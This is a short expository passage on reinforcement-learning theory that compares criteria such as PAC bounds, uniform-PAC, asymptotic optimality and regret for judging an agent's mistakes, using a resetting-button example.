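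Limits on expected cost suit harms that recur and add up, such as wear on a machine or energy use. PAC bounds suit learning in a simulator, where crashes are harmless and the designer wants to know how much training is enough. Uniform-PAC suits a long series of separate cases in which a few serious errors are tolerable but must eventually stop. Asymptotic optimality makes sense only if nothing the agent does can cause lasting harm and the class of environments is too wide for any finite bound. In that case, it at least rules out agents that follow a poor policy forever.

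Regret is usually the best criterion when mistakes are recoverable and the losses are of the same kind. Suppose again that the button resets every morning and the usual payoffs apply each day. An agent that presses on the first day and then acts on what it has learned loses at most 1/2 over 1,000 days. If an agent's lifetime probability of pressing in the bad environment is limited to 1 per cent, the same limit applies in the good environment, where it loses about 495 over the same period.
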